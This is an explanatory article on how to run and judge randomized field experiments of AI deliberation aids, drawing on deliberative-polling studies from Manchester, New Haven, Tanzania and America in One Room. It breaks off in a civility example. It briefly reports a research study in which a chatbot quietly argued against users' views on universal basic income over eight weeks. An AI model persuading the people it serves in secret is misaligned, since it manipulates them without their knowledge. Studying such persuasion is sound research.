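# Field experiments on AI tools for civic deliberation

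## What is a field experiment on an AI deliberation aid?

Civic deliberation is discussion in which members of the public weigh reasons and evidence on a public question, usually to advise a government that has to decide it. An AI deliberation aid is an AI tool that moderates, summarizes, mediates, rephrases or asks questions to improve such a discussion. A field experiment is a randomized trial run where people would really use the tool, with participants and stakes close to those of real use. Researchers randomly assign some groups to use the aid. The other groups hold the same discussion with the same materials and time but without the aid, which is called unaided deliberation.

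### Deliberation, debate and polling

Debaters defend the positions they came with, and they succeed when the audience sides with them. People who deliberate also give reasons, but each of them should be willing to end up somewhere else if the reasons on the other side are good enough. Polling involves no exchange at all. A pollster collects the opinions people happen to hold and counts them. As Tessler, Evans and colleagues point out in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (2026), polls typically cover a small number of judgments, leave no room to discuss other points of view, and can be sensitive to the wording of the questions. (A deliberative poll combines the two, by surveying a random sample before and after its members discuss an issue.)

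On the deliberative view of democracy, as Weinberg explains it in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (2026), the legitimacy of a collective decision depends on the quality of the reasoning behind it, and adding up preferences is not enough. The view requires that participants have relevant information and can speak and be heard on roughly equal terms. They should argue for the common good rather than for strategic advantage, and an outsider should be able to trace the outcome back to what they said. An AI tool could help or hinder any of these conditions.

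In a recent example from Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends on how their county government should use AI and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) reports over 1,000 such assemblies and juries worldwide and describes them as slow, resource-intensive and hard to scale. Skilled facilitators are part of the expense. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) looked up 316 American meeting facilitators and found that the middle half charged between $1,500 and $3,000 a day. At those rates, a city that wanted a professional in each of a hundred small groups would pay at least $150,000 for one day, which helps explain the interest in software.

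### What the tools do in a session

Moderators manage a conversation while it happens. The Stanford Online Deliberation Platform, which Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong describe in *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (2026), hosts video discussions, ideally for groups of 8 to 15 people. It keeps a queue of speakers, caps monologues, privately prompts people who have been quiet, and displays arguments that the organizers have vetted. It offers no opinions or summaries. Moderators built on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, tend to intervene more. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), built one for text chats. Whenever someone posts a message, a language model scores three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary of the discussion, a nudge to a silent member, and a devil's advocate message for groups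 that seem to be agreeing too fast. If the highest score is above 70, the system writes and sends that message. A simpler variant, in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025), adds arguments that the group has not raised.

Mediators draft a statement that the whole group might accept. The best-known is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In the procedure Tessler and colleagues describe, each participant writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One model drafts many candidate group statements, such as 32, and another predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule and shows participants the winner or a few of the top candidates. Participants rank the statements they receive and critique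 the top-ranked one. The system then drafts revisions, and participants rank again. The process takes about 15 minutes per question and doesn't require participants to talk to one another.

Rephrasing assistants help reword a single message before anyone else reads it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants received suggested wordings as they typed to groups of three or four. The usual hope is that such tools will make the other side feel better understood. Chwalisz and colleagues are wary of versions that remove harsh language, because they think tolerating conflict is one of the abilities people come to an assembly to practice.

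Questioners are AI aids that prompt people to reflect, often before the group meets. Li, Qian and colleagues, in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), had participants chat for seven minutes with a model instructed to stay neutral. Its questions led them to state their view, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and work out how an opponent might reason. The chat was designed so that participants would supply the reasoning themselves.

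Working products mix these functions. Deliberation.io, a platform from Stanford and MIT researchers, combines a questioning dialogue, a display of how other users' opinions are distributed, and AI-written follow-up questions, according to *HAI's Digital Economy Lab launches deliberation platform in DC* (The Stanford Daily, 2025). If a trial of such a package found a good result, it would not show which part was responsible.

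### 600 residents and a transport plan

Imagine a city that wants residents' advice on a transport plan that would turn car lanes into bus lanes and raise parking charges. The city invites 600 residents and, for simplicity, all of them come. They read the same briefing and meet online in 100 groups of six. Fifty groups get an AI moderator that summarizes the discussion and encourages quiet members to speak, and the other fifty deliberate without one. Everyone answers a survey before and after, and the council will see the results before it votes.

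Now suppose the city had skipped the comparison and given the moderator to all 100 groups. Afterwards, 85 percent of residents call the discussion worthwhile, and support for the bus lanes has risen from 45 to 57 percent. Without that comparison, neither result is a reason to buy the software, though the transport department would probably want to.

People often enjoy being asked for their views, so residents without the moderator might have been just as pleased with the evening. Even if they were less pleased, satisfaction is a poor guide to what happened in the discussion. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of three discussed how to split a real donation budget among charities, with an AI facilitator in some rounds and without one in others. Participants preferred the facilitated rounds, mainly because they found them more inclusive.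 Yet neither the surveys nor the transcripts showed more equal participation, and agreement within groups did not significantly improve. The facilitator's presence also shifted some charities' shares, by up to 5.5 percentage points. The discussions lasted only five minutes, so they are weak evidence of how a long evening on bus lanes would go, but they show that people can be happy with a process that changed their decision without making participation more equal.

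The rise in support has too many possible causes. Residents read a briefing, heard from neighbors who ride the bus, and perhaps saw a news story about the plan that week. Had the unaided groups gone from 45 to 56 percent, the moderator's contribution would be one point out of twelve. Real projects run into a version of this problem. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzes opinion change in three large deliberation events, one of which had no control group, and for that event the analysis could not compare what happened to opinions with what would have happened without any deliberation. (To judge the moderator, the city needs a different comparison group, one that deliberates without the tool.)

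### Potential outcomes and the lottery

The city needs to know how each group would have done under the other condition. Statisticians formalize this with potential outcomes. Suppose readers score every transcript from 0 to 100 for how well the members supported what they said, without knowing which groups had the moderator. Group *i* then has two potential scores, Y<sub>i</sub>(1) if the city assigns it the moderator and Y<sub>i</sub>(0) if the city does not. The moderator's effect on that group is Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0). Nobody can observe both scores, because each group meets only once, under one condition. The table shows invented values of both scores for four groups.

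| Group | Score with AI moderator | Score unaided | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| B | 62 | 60 | 2 |
| C | 48 | 42 | 6 |
| D | 44 | 40 | 4 |
| Average | 56 | 52 | 4 |

The moderator raises scores by 4 points on average. Suppose the city gives it to the groups that ask first, and those are the confident ones, A and B. The city then compares their average of 66 with an average of 41 for C and D, and concludes that the moderator added 25 points. If officials instead give it to C and D because they expect those groups to struggle, the moderator appears to lower scores by 17 points. Both comparisons mostly measure how the groups differed to begin with.

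Random assignment breaks the link between what a group is like and what it gets. There are six ways to choose two groups out of four, and a fair lottery makes them equally likely. The six comparisons come out at 25, 9, 6, 2, −1 and −17, which average exactly 4. So the method has no lean in either direction, although any single draw can be badly off. With fifty groups on each side very lopsided draws become rare, and statisticians can calculate how far luck alone is likely to have pushed the result. That is why a randomized comparison permits a causal claim. (The notation does assume that a group's score depends only on its own assignment, which fails if residents from different groups compare notes, a problem known as interference.)

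The lottery makes it possible to estimate the assignment effect, also called the intent-to-treat effect, which is the average difference made by being assigned to a condition, whether or not people took it up. In symbols, it is the average of Y<sub>i</sub>(1) − Y<sub>i</sub>(0) over all the groups. Suppose ten of the fifty groups with a moderator mute it after five minutes. They still count as moderator groups, because the unaided half contains similar groups that would have muted it too. Nobody can identify those groups, so dropping the ten from the moderator half would make the two halves less comparable. If the moderator adds 5 points in the forty groups that keep it on and nothing in the ten that mute it, the assignment effect is 4 points. This number is useful to the city because it includes the groups that ignore the moderator, and the city can't force them to use it.

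Fresh and Shin warn in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) that random assignment does not by itself identify the effect of the conversation that follows, because the participants help to produce it. In their example, a therapist and an internet troll are both assigned a rude chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so the two have very different experiences under the same assignment. In the transport example, it would be misleading to compare moderated groups that received many nudges with those that received few. Because silence triggers nudges, the heavily nudged groups would be the ones with silent members, and the nudges would look harmful even if every one of them had helped.

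### How close to real use?

Trials differ in how closely they resemble the deliberation that the city cares about. Survey experiments resemble it least, because each person encounters the treatment alone, in a questionnaire. Laboratory-style online experiments come closer. Live groups talk to one another, but on the researchers' platform and about a task the researchers set. Córdova and colleagues, for example, had groups pick the best of three fictional job candidates, a task designed to have a correct answer, which a transport plan does not have. *Beyond the Townhall* (2026) is closer to civic life because its participants act as citizens of a fictitious city and judge a planning project. A field experiment would put the question to people who will be affected by the decision.

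A pilot can be realistic without random assignment. For example, Washington, D.C. used deliberation.io at a town hall on AI in July 2025, with real residents and a real question of city policy. The news site StateScoop reported that the city's technology office credited the platform with helping officials understand how residents feel about AI. The office may well be right, but its impression of its own tool doesn't show what the same residents would have said at an ordinary town hall.

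Most existing trials of these aids are laboratory-style and use paid participants recruited online. Córdova and colleagues (414 people), Parisi and colleagues (879), Li and colleagues (1,173) and Alsobay and colleagues (1,475) all recruited through Prolific, a marketplace for study participants. The research on the Habermas Machine also relied mainly on convenience samples, meaning whoever was easy to recruit. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes the exception, a virtual citizens' assembly with a demographically representative sample of the United Kingdom. It met for three weekly one-hour sessions in 2023, without the expert testimony that a real assembly would hear. Gelauff and colleagues point to a trial in Finland that came closer to ordinary practice. It randomly assigned participants to meet in person with a human moderator, by video with a human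 moderator, or on the Stanford platform with no human moderator. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. Because every group had some form of moderation, we can't tell from the trial what automated moderation adds to unaided deliberation.

A study of persuasion, a related subject, shows most clearly how much the setting can matter. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely answers spread), while a single openly persuasive conversation inside a survey moved them by 0.36. One reason for the gap is that 40 percent of the people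 assigned to the stealthy chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned the policy. But even if the entire effect came from the other 60 percent, it would be only about 0.057 for them, so this explains only part of the gap. The two chatbots also differed in how openly they argued, so the setting does not account for all of the tenfold difference. An AI moderator's effects may shrink less between a study of Prolific participants and a city hall meeting, because everyone at the meeting is present when it speaks. Residents can still ignore it, though, just as chatbot users can change the subject.

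## What did deliberative polling teach about testing deliberation?

Political scientists had been trying to measure the effects of organized discussion for decades before anyone used a language model to moderate one. Their main tool was the deliberative poll. According to the Center for Deliberative Democracy's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, James Fishkin of Stanford University originated the idea in 1988 and has directed or advised every such event so far. He also co-wrote the main evaluations of the method, so much of the evidence comes from people with a stake in it.

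Organizers use a deliberative poll to estimate what the public would think with better information and more time, and they usually proceed like this:

1. They draw a random sample of the population and interview its members about an issue.
2. They invite the people they interviewed to a weekend of discussion, usually for a payment, and send those who accept a briefing booklet with the main proposals and the arguments for and against each.
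3. At the event, they randomly assign participants to small groups. A trained moderator keeps each group on topic and makes sure that competing arguments get a hearing.
4. The groups prepare questions and put them to a balanced panel of experts or politicians.
5. Participants privately answer the questions from the first interview again.

The result of a deliberative poll is the change in the sample's answers, and participants don't have to reach a verdict. The debate over testing deliberation has been about what causes that change.

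### Before and after in Manchester

The first deliberative poll, on crime, took place in Manchester in April 1994. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell (2002) report in *Considered Opinions* that interviewers questioned 869 people across Britain, 301 of whom attended the weekend event. Participants spent five and a half hours in small groups and five hours questioning experts and members of parliament. The average answer changed by a statistically significant amount on 35 of 52 opinion items. On a five-point scale, support for sending more offenders to prison fell from 3.68 to 3.19, and support for the right to silence under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19. The share of participants who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50 to 80 percent.

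Some averages barely changed even though many participants changed their answers. Average support for the death penalty was 3.80 before deliberation and 3.79 after, yet only 58 percent of participants gave the same answer both times. Luskin and colleagues count such individual changes as a success for the method. But they also cite Philip Converse's finding that many survey respondents answer the same question differently on different occasions because they have no firm opinion to report. Some of the other 42 percent would presumably have changed their answer even if they had stayed at home. We can't tell how many, because the Manchester poll had no comparison group that stayed at home.

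The changes in the averages have a similar weakness, since the whole country might have been changing its mind about prisons that month. Luskin and colleagues reply that nothing in the news seemed capable of causing this. They add that, on four of five groups of policy questions, the participants who knew most at the end had moved furthest in the direction the whole sample moved. But news could also produce this pattern, since people who follow it closely would both do well on a quiz and react most to it. Their better evidence comes from eight later polls on electricity supply in the United States, which used nearly identical questionnaires with different participants and partly different experts, and had the same broad results each time. This makes a freak news story an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out effects that occur at every event, such as people thinking harder about a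 subject because an interviewer has asked them about it.

### Controls who only answered the questionnaire

Later organizers added comparison groups of people who answered the questions but did not attend. The National Issues Convention, held in Austin, Texas, in 1996, had two such groups. One was a random half of the people who had given the first interview but did not attend. The other was a fresh random sample, interviewed at about the time the event ended. Luskin and colleagues report that most of the significant changes among participants still held when participants were compared with either group. Neither group was ideal, because the first consisted of people who had stayed away and the second had never had the first interview.

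If controls answer both questionnaires, researchers can calculate a difference-in-differences, which is the change among deliberators minus the change among controls:

(D<sub>after</sub> − D<sub>before</sub>) − (C<sub>after</sub> − C<sub>before</sub>)

Here D and C are the average answers of the two groups. In the transport example, suppose support for the bus lanes rises from 45 to 56 percent among residents who deliberate, and from 40 to 44 percent among controls who only fill in the surveys. The difference-in-differences is 11 − 4 = 7 points. The subtraction removes any constant gap between the groups, such as the deliberators' higher initial support. But it assumes that without the event, the deliberators' support would also have risen by 4 points. If they follow news about buses more closely than the controls do, it might have risen by 8 anyway, and then deliberation added only 3.

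### New Haven and the order of topics

Comparing participants with a control group that stays at home can show that a deliberative event changed opinions, but not which part of the event changed them. Participants anticipate the event, read a booklet, discuss the issues with their families beforehand, meet strangers, hear experts and talk informally outside the sessions. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (2010), Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues found a way to separate the effects of the formal sessions from those of everything else while still letting every participant attend all the sessions.

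Of 1,032 people interviewed in and around New Haven, Connecticut, 133 came to a weekend of discussion in March 2002. They discussed whether the regional airport should offer more flights and whether towns should share the tax revenue from new businesses. The organizers formed 16 small groups and drew lots to decide the order of topics. Eight groups discussed the airport in the first session on Saturday and revenue sharing in the second, and the other eight did the reverse. Everyone filled in an extra questionnaire between the two sessions. By then both halves had accepted the same invitation, received the same booklet and spent one session deliberating, so they differed only in the topic they had discussed.

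The table gives the average changes on two scales from −1 to 1. Higher revenue-sharing scores mean a stronger preference for voluntary or state-encouraged sharing over letting each town keep its own revenue. Higher airport scores mean a stronger preference for expanding flights over ending them.

| | Revenue sharing first (68 people) | Airport first (64 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue sharing: first interview to end of first session | +0.313 | −0.012 |
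| Revenue sharing: end of first session to end of weekend | +0.090 | +0.318 |
| Airport: first interview to end of first session | −0.085 | −0.168 |
| Airport: end of first session to end of weekend | +0.033 | +0.004 |

On revenue sharing, the groups that had discussed the issue changed their views substantially, while the others did not change theirs at all. When the others discussed it later, their views changed just as much, though that figure includes a Sunday session in which everyone returned to both issues. This second result is a valuable check because the eight groups in each half questioned the experts together, so a single persuasive exchange could have swayed all eight. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the small-group discussions from that of the expert panels, since each session included both.

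By contrast, discussing airport expansion had no clear effect on opinions about it. Support fell by 0.168 in the groups that had discussed it and by 0.085 in those that hadn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.392). Most of the change seems to have happened before the weekend, while people read the booklet and talked at home. Farrar and colleagues think discussion added little because people had already heard the arguments. In the year before the event, the region's main newspaper ran 74 articles on airport expansion and mentioned revenue sharing seven times. Two issues are limited evidence, but a note in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* adds some support. Across seven deliberative polls, the more participants knew at the start, the less their average opinions changed (a correlation of −0.61). A city that tests an AI moderator on a plan its residents have argued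 about for a year should expect less opinion change from deliberation, with or without the moderator.

Farrar and colleagues also measured how participants ranked the options. Suppose a third of voters rank three plans in the order x, y, z, another third y, z, x, and the rest z, x, y. Two-to-one majorities then prefer x to y, y to z, and z to x, so the winner depends on which pair comes to a vote. This cannot happen if the options can be lined up, say from left to right, so that each voter's support falls steadily on either side of a favorite. Theorists call such preferences single-peaked. People who agree on how to line up the options can still disagree completely about which one is best.

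The researchers calculated the largest proportion of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. On revenue sharing, this proportion rose from 0.47 to 0.78 in the groups that discussed the issue first. In the other groups, it rose from 0.56 to 0.63 over the same period and reached 0.84 by the end of the weekend. On the airport, it changed little in either half. So the sessions appear to have changed people's opinions and also given them a shared picture of how the tax options related to one another.

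### A video or two days of talk in Tanzania

Everyone in the New Haven comparison had chosen to come, but in Tanzania, researchers randomized people before they could decide whether to deliberate. For *Deliberative Democracy and the Resource Curse*, Sandefur, Birdsall and colleagues (2020) asked 2,001 adults in 200 villages and urban blocks what the government should do with the natural gas the country had discovered. The gas was worth roughly fifteen times Tanzania's annual economic output.

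In 100 of those places, picked at random, seven of the ten people interviewed saw a half-hour video about the policy options, for a total of 702 viewers. A second lottery selected 401 of them for a two-day deliberative poll in Dar es Salaam in April 2015, with travel and accommodation paid, and 370 went. The other 301 viewers formed an information-only arm. The remaining three people in each place received neither treatment, and the researchers found no sign that new opinions had spread to them from their neighbors. Respondents in the other 100 places were the controls. Some weeks later, interviewers reached 1,857 of the original 2,001 respondents by phone.

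The table shows the effect of being assigned to each treatment, in standard deviations, compared with the controls. The deliberation column therefore includes everyone invited to Dar es Salaam, even the 31 who didn't go.

| Outcome | Video and deliberation | Video only |
|---|---|---|
| Support for exporting gas over cheap energy at home | 0.267 | −0.022 |
| Support for saving the revenue over spending it | −0.036 | 0.009 |
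| Support for cash payments to households | −0.288 | −0.011 |
| Support for social services over infrastructure | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| Support for transparency and oversight | 0.141 | 0.016 |
| Knowledge about the gas discovery | 0.333 | 0.129 |

The video increased people's knowledge but didn't change their opinions. Deliberation changed several opinions, though the estimate for transparency is uncertain, at only about 1.8 times its standard error. *Democratic Deliberation and the Resource Curse* (2022), the journal version, attributes the effects to deliberation and not to information alone.

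That conclusion goes slightly too far. The deliberators also spent two days with experts, and their knowledge scores rose more than twice as much as those of people who saw only the video, so they received more information as well as more discussion. To separate their effects, the researchers would have needed an arm that spent two days in Dar es Salaam reading and listening to the same experts without small-group discussion. The trial does show that a short, well-made briefing is no substitute for the whole event.

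The Tanzanian design is by far the least vulnerable to self-selection. About 92 percent of the people invited to deliberate did so, compared with 35 percent of those interviewed for Manchester and 13 percent of those interviewed for New Haven.

Sandefur and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to small groups and facilitators, so they could test whether people drifted toward their facilitator's opinions, a concern that also applies to AI moderators. They found almost no relationship (coefficient 0.023, standard error 0.026). A similar test for the opinions of fellow group members also found no significant effect, but its standard errors were around 0.2, so it could have missed a fair amount of influence.

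### The climate poll on an AI-assisted platform

All of these events relied on human moderators. So did America in One Room, a 2019 national poll of more than 500 registered voters, described in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). A follow-up study, *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), found that a year later the participants differed from a questionnaire-only control group in whom they intended to vote for and in how they voted.

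The 2021 successor, on climate and energy, moved online and replaced the human moderators with the Stanford platform. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. Besides running the speaking queue, the platform limits each turn to 45 seconds, intervenes when language becomes uncivil and produces transcripts almost immediately. It takes the group through an agenda of proposals and helps the members choose two questions for the experts. It polls the members on whether they are ready to move on from a proposal, and doesn't judge for itself whether they have discussed it enough. For that reason the researchers call it "AI-assisted" and avoid the term AI facilitation.

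The survey organization NORC drew two separate samples from its standing panel of Americans, which it recruits by random sampling. In the first sample, 962 people deliberated in 104 small groups. The 661 people in the second only answered the questionnaires. Both samples answered questionnaires in August 2021, in late September after the deliberation, and in October 2022, shortly before the midterm elections.

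The deliberators' answers changed significantly from before to after deliberation on 66 of 72 policy questions, mostly toward doing more about climate change. For the comparison with controls, the researchers focused on the 27 questions that divided the parties most sharply. On each of these, at least 15 percent of Democrats had chosen one end of a scale from 0 to 10 and at least 15 percent of Republicans had chosen the other. The researchers aligned the scales so that 0 was most favorable to climate action and 10 least, then averaged each person's 27 answers into a policy score. A stricter rule, which also required half of each party to be on opposite sides, left nine questions and gave similar but noisier results.

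In the difference-in-differences analysis, answers to 22 of the 27 questions changed significantly compared with the controls. People who began with the most conservative scores moved furthest. On many issues, Republican support for climate action rose from about 35 percent to 55 percent or more. Some movement went the other way, with Democrats becoming more willing to include new nuclear plants. Deliberators also became more worried about the environment and agreed more with four statements about the causes and dangers of climate change.

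The controls' average score hardly changed, but controls who started at the extremes drifted toward the middle. This is probably regression to the mean. Someone who picks 10 partly because of a passing mood is likely to pick something lower next time. In a study without controls, that drift would have looked like deliberation bringing the parties together.

### Were the deliberators different to begin with?

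Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues describe the study as a controlled experiment, but unlike the Tanzania study, it had no lottery. NORC did not randomly choose who would deliberate from a pool of people willing to do so. The deliberators had agreed to discuss energy policy with strangers on video and had then turned up, whereas the controls had agreed only to fill in a questionnaire.

NORC weighted the samples to make them comparable, and the researchers' regressions adjust for education, age, income, party leaning, state of residence and several other characteristics. These adjustments cannot balance unmeasured traits, such as curiosity about the other side's arguments. A note in *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* makes the same point about earlier polls with separate control samples. Both samples lose people to non-response, but unequally, so the comparison provides weaker evidence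 than full random assignment would.

A difference-in-differences removes any constant difference between the samples, but it would still mislead if people willing to deliberate were about to change their minds anyway. For this to explain a 20-point jump among Republicans, those who accept such invitations must have been about to swing that far in seven weeks, while otherwise similar Republicans stayed put. That is hard to believe, so the broad finding that deliberation moved opinions seems safe. A shift of two or three points would be less certain, because a modest difference in openness could produce all of it. The effect that an AI moderator adds to deliberation could easily be that small.

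The result also describes only people who agreed to participate. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues hope that automated moderation will allow deliberation on a mass scale, but a mass program would have to reach many people who would rather not take part.

### How much did the AI contribute?

The climate study had no groups with a human moderator and no groups without any moderator. Write Y(platform) for a person's policy score after deliberating on the platform, Y(unaided) for the score after the same deliberation without the AI, and Y(home) for the score after staying at home. Then:

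Y(platform) − Y(home) = [Y(platform) − Y(unaided)] + [Y(unaided) − Y(home)]

The study estimates the left-hand side, but its data can't be used to limit the first bracket on the right, which is the AI's own contribution. Suppose people on the platform moved by 1 point relative to those at home. The platform added 0.4 if unaided groups would have moved by 0.6, but it reduced the movement by 0.2 if they would have moved by 1.2. The study would have reported 1 point in both cases.

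Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues asked instead whether an automated process can produce the kinds of change they had seen in face-to-face polls. Comparing participants with people who didn't deliberate is a reasonable first step. They also report that participants rated the platform at least as highly as participants in other projects had rated human moderators. Because the events and participants differed, the ratings are weak evidence about which moderator is better. The Finnish trial offers better evidence on that point because it used random assignment. Neither study had the unaided groups needed to estimate the first bracket.

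### Votes a year later

*Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* claims that deliberation made people more deliberative voters, meaning voters who connect their considered policy priorities with their vote. In October 2022, deliberators and controls rated the importance of nine issues, including climate change, and stated which party they wanted to control Congress. The climate rating was strongly connected with party preference among deliberators, but had almost no connection with it among controls. In the statistical model, deliberators who rated climate as most important were 10 percent more likely than similar controls to favor Democratic control, while deliberators who thought it unimportant were 23 percent less likely.

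People rated the importance of climate a year after the deliberation, which may have affected their ratings. Deliberators who called climate important may therefore differ from controls who did, and comparing the two can mislead. In an invented example, 50 of 100 controls and 50 of 100 deliberators favor Democratic control. Deliberation changes nobody's preferred party and only persuades 15 more supporters of the Democrats to call climate important.

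| | Controls | Deliberators |
|---|---|---|
| Call climate important | 20 of 40 favor Democrats (50%) | 35 of 55 favor Democrats (64%) |
| Call climate unimportant | 30 of 60 favor Democrats (50%) | 15 of 45 favor Democrats (33%) |

The example produces the published pattern, with deliberators more Democratic in the top row and less Democratic in the bottom row, even though no one in it has switched parties. People have instead adjusted their priorities to fit their party, which is close to the opposite of deliberative voting. The real analysis adjusts for party identification and for the policy score before deliberation, which should remove some of this sorting, but nobody knows how much remains. Comparing the party preferences of all deliberators with those of all controls would avoid the problem, because it wouldn't divide people by an answer they gave after the deliberation.

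Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues address doubts about the result with a placebo test. They repeated the analysis using people's ratings of the importance of crime, and then of threats to democracy, neither of which the groups had discussed. Both ratings strongly predicted which party people preferred, and did so equally well among deliberators and controls. This is good evidence that the deliberating sample didn't simply contain more politically consistent people, who would presumably have been more consistent about crime too. It is weaker evidence against the sorting in the example, which involves only climate and so would not be detected by the test. Crime and democracy were also already closely tied to party in both samples, so deliberation had less room to strengthen the tie.

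### Tracing the path from deliberation to priorities

To explain how a few sessions could still matter a year later, the researchers turned to mediation analysis. This method divides an effect into a part that passes through some intermediate variable, the mediator, and a part that doesn't. In its simplest form it uses two equations:

M = i<sub>1</sub> + aT + e<sub>1</sub>

Y = i<sub>2</sub> + c′T + bM + e<sub>2</sub>

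T is 1 for deliberators and 0 for controls. M is the mediator, such as worry about the environment, and Y is the outcome, such as how important climate was to someone's vote. The i terms are constants, and the e terms stand for everything else that affects M and Y. Deliberation raises worry by a, and each extra point of worry raises climate's importance to the vote by b, so the indirect effect is a × b. The direct effect is c′.

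The researchers tried three mediators (worry, beliefs and knowledge about climate) and measured each as a change up to September 2021 and as a change up to October 2022. Five of these six versions showed an indirect effect on the importance of climate. Both versions of the belief scale and the later version of the knowledge scale showed an indirect effect on the preferred party in Congress, but the other three versions did not.

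These estimates depend on an assumption called sequential ignorability, which has two parts. Given the background variables in the model, who deliberates must be as good as random. Each person's level of worry must also be as good as random among deliberators, and likewise among controls. A lottery would have guaranteed the first part, but the climate study only approximates one. Even a lottery would not guarantee the second part, because it doesn't assign people their level of worry.

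Suppose deliberation raises worry by 1 point, and worry has no effect on how people vote. Some participants live near a river that has begun to flood, which makes them more worried and also makes climate matter more to their vote. If the model has no variable for the river, its estimate of worry's effect will include the river's influence. The estimate of b might be 0.5, giving an indirect effect of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 when the true figure is zero. The versions that run to October 2022 also take the mediator and the outcome from the same survey, so a person who had decided that climate was a voting issue might report more worry as a result. To test whether deliberation affects votes through worry, researchers would have to vary the worry, perhaps by giving a random half of the groups a briefing on local flood damage. Even then, the briefing would probably teach people something as well as worry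 them.

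## What is the treatment, and what should it be compared with?

What an AI deliberation aid writes depends on what people have written to it, so researchers who test one randomly assign a rule for responding rather than a fixed text, such as a briefing on flood damage. Before choosing a comparison, they need to decide whether they want to know the effect of that rule, of a particular message, or of the kind of conversation they hope the rule will produce.

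### Assignment, policy, conversation and feature

Fresh and Shin give each of these its own symbol. Their framework covers one person, *i*, who exchanges messages with one AI system.

- Z<sub>i</sub> is the assignment, meaning the condition the lottery gives the person.
- π is the policy, the rule that turns the conversation so far into the AI's next message. It includes the instructions, the model and the model's settings.
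- C<sub>i</sub> is the conversation that actually takes place.
- D<sub>i</sub> is a feature of that conversation, such as how uncivil it was.

Write A<sub>t</sub> for the AI's message at turn *t*, R<sub>t</sub> for the person's message, and H<sub>t</sub> for everything written before the AI's turn. The conversation is then C = (A<sub>0</sub>, R<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>1</sub>, R<sub>2</sub>, …, A<sub>T</sub>). Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the policy sets a probability for each possible message:

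A<sub>t</sub> ~ π<sub>t</sub>( · | H<sub>t</sub>)

Since H<sub>t</sub> contains the person's own messages, a hostile person and a patient one will draw different replies from the same policy.

The table lists five effects that researchers might want to know, each averaged over participants. Randomization identifies an effect if a simple comparison of the randomized groups would reveal it, given enough participants.

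| Effect | Comparison | Question | Does randomizing the condition identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment | Y(z) − Y(z′) | What difference does it make to be put in this condition? | Yes |
| Policy | Y(π) − Y(π′) | What happens if we deploy this system instead of that one? | Yes, if the arms differ only in policy and the policy stays the same throughout |
| Message | Y(H<sub>t</sub>, a) − Y(H<sub>t</sub>, a′) | What if the AI had sent a different message at this point? | No |
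| Conversation | Y(c) − Y(c′) | What if the person had had a different conversation? | No |
| Feature | Y(d) − Y(d′) | What if the conversation had been, say, more civil? | No |

Assignment and policy are easy to confuse. If the city tells moderated groups that an AI is present and shows them a short tutorial, the notice and tutorial are part of the assignment but not the policy. To isolate the policy's effect, both arms would need the same notice and tutorial.

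Researchers can identify the effect of an opening message by randomizing it, because nobody has replied yet. Later messages are harder to study because they depend partly on people's earlier replies. Their meaning also depends on the conversation so far. An assurance that the AI understands a person's concern may seem sincere after a friendly exchange but patronizing after several dismissive replies.

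### The therapist and the troll with numbers

In Fresh and Shin's example of the therapist and the internet troll, a researcher wants to know how incivility affects trust in democratic institutions. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the participants are like the therapist and half are like the troll, and that incivility has no effect on anyone's trust.

| Participant | Assigned chatbot | Incivility of the conversation (0–10) | Trust afterwards (0–100) |
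|---|---|---|---|
| Therapist | Civil | 1 | 70 |
| Therapist | Rude | 2 | 70 |
| Troll | Civil | 5 | 30 |
| Troll | Rude | 9 | 30 |

Average trust is 50 with either chatbot, so the experiment correctly finds that assignment has no effect. But a researcher who sorts the transcripts by incivility will find an average trust of 30 after the uncivil conversations and 70 after the civil ones. This gap exists because trolls trusted institutions less to begin with, not because incivility reduced trust. Looking only at people assigned to the rude chatbot doesn't solve the problem, because that group also includes both trolls and other people.

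### A moderator meant to raise civility

Suppose the city wants its AI moderator to make the transport discussions more civil. When a resident writes something hostile, the moderator asks the group to stick to the plan and restates the complaint in milder words. (Fresh and Shin's two-party notation needs extending because a group's history contains six people's messages instead of one person's, but the difficulty is the same.) Groups with the moderator average 6 uncivil messages, and groups without it average 10. Residents' willingness to accept the council's decision averages 62 out of 100 with the moderator and 60 without.

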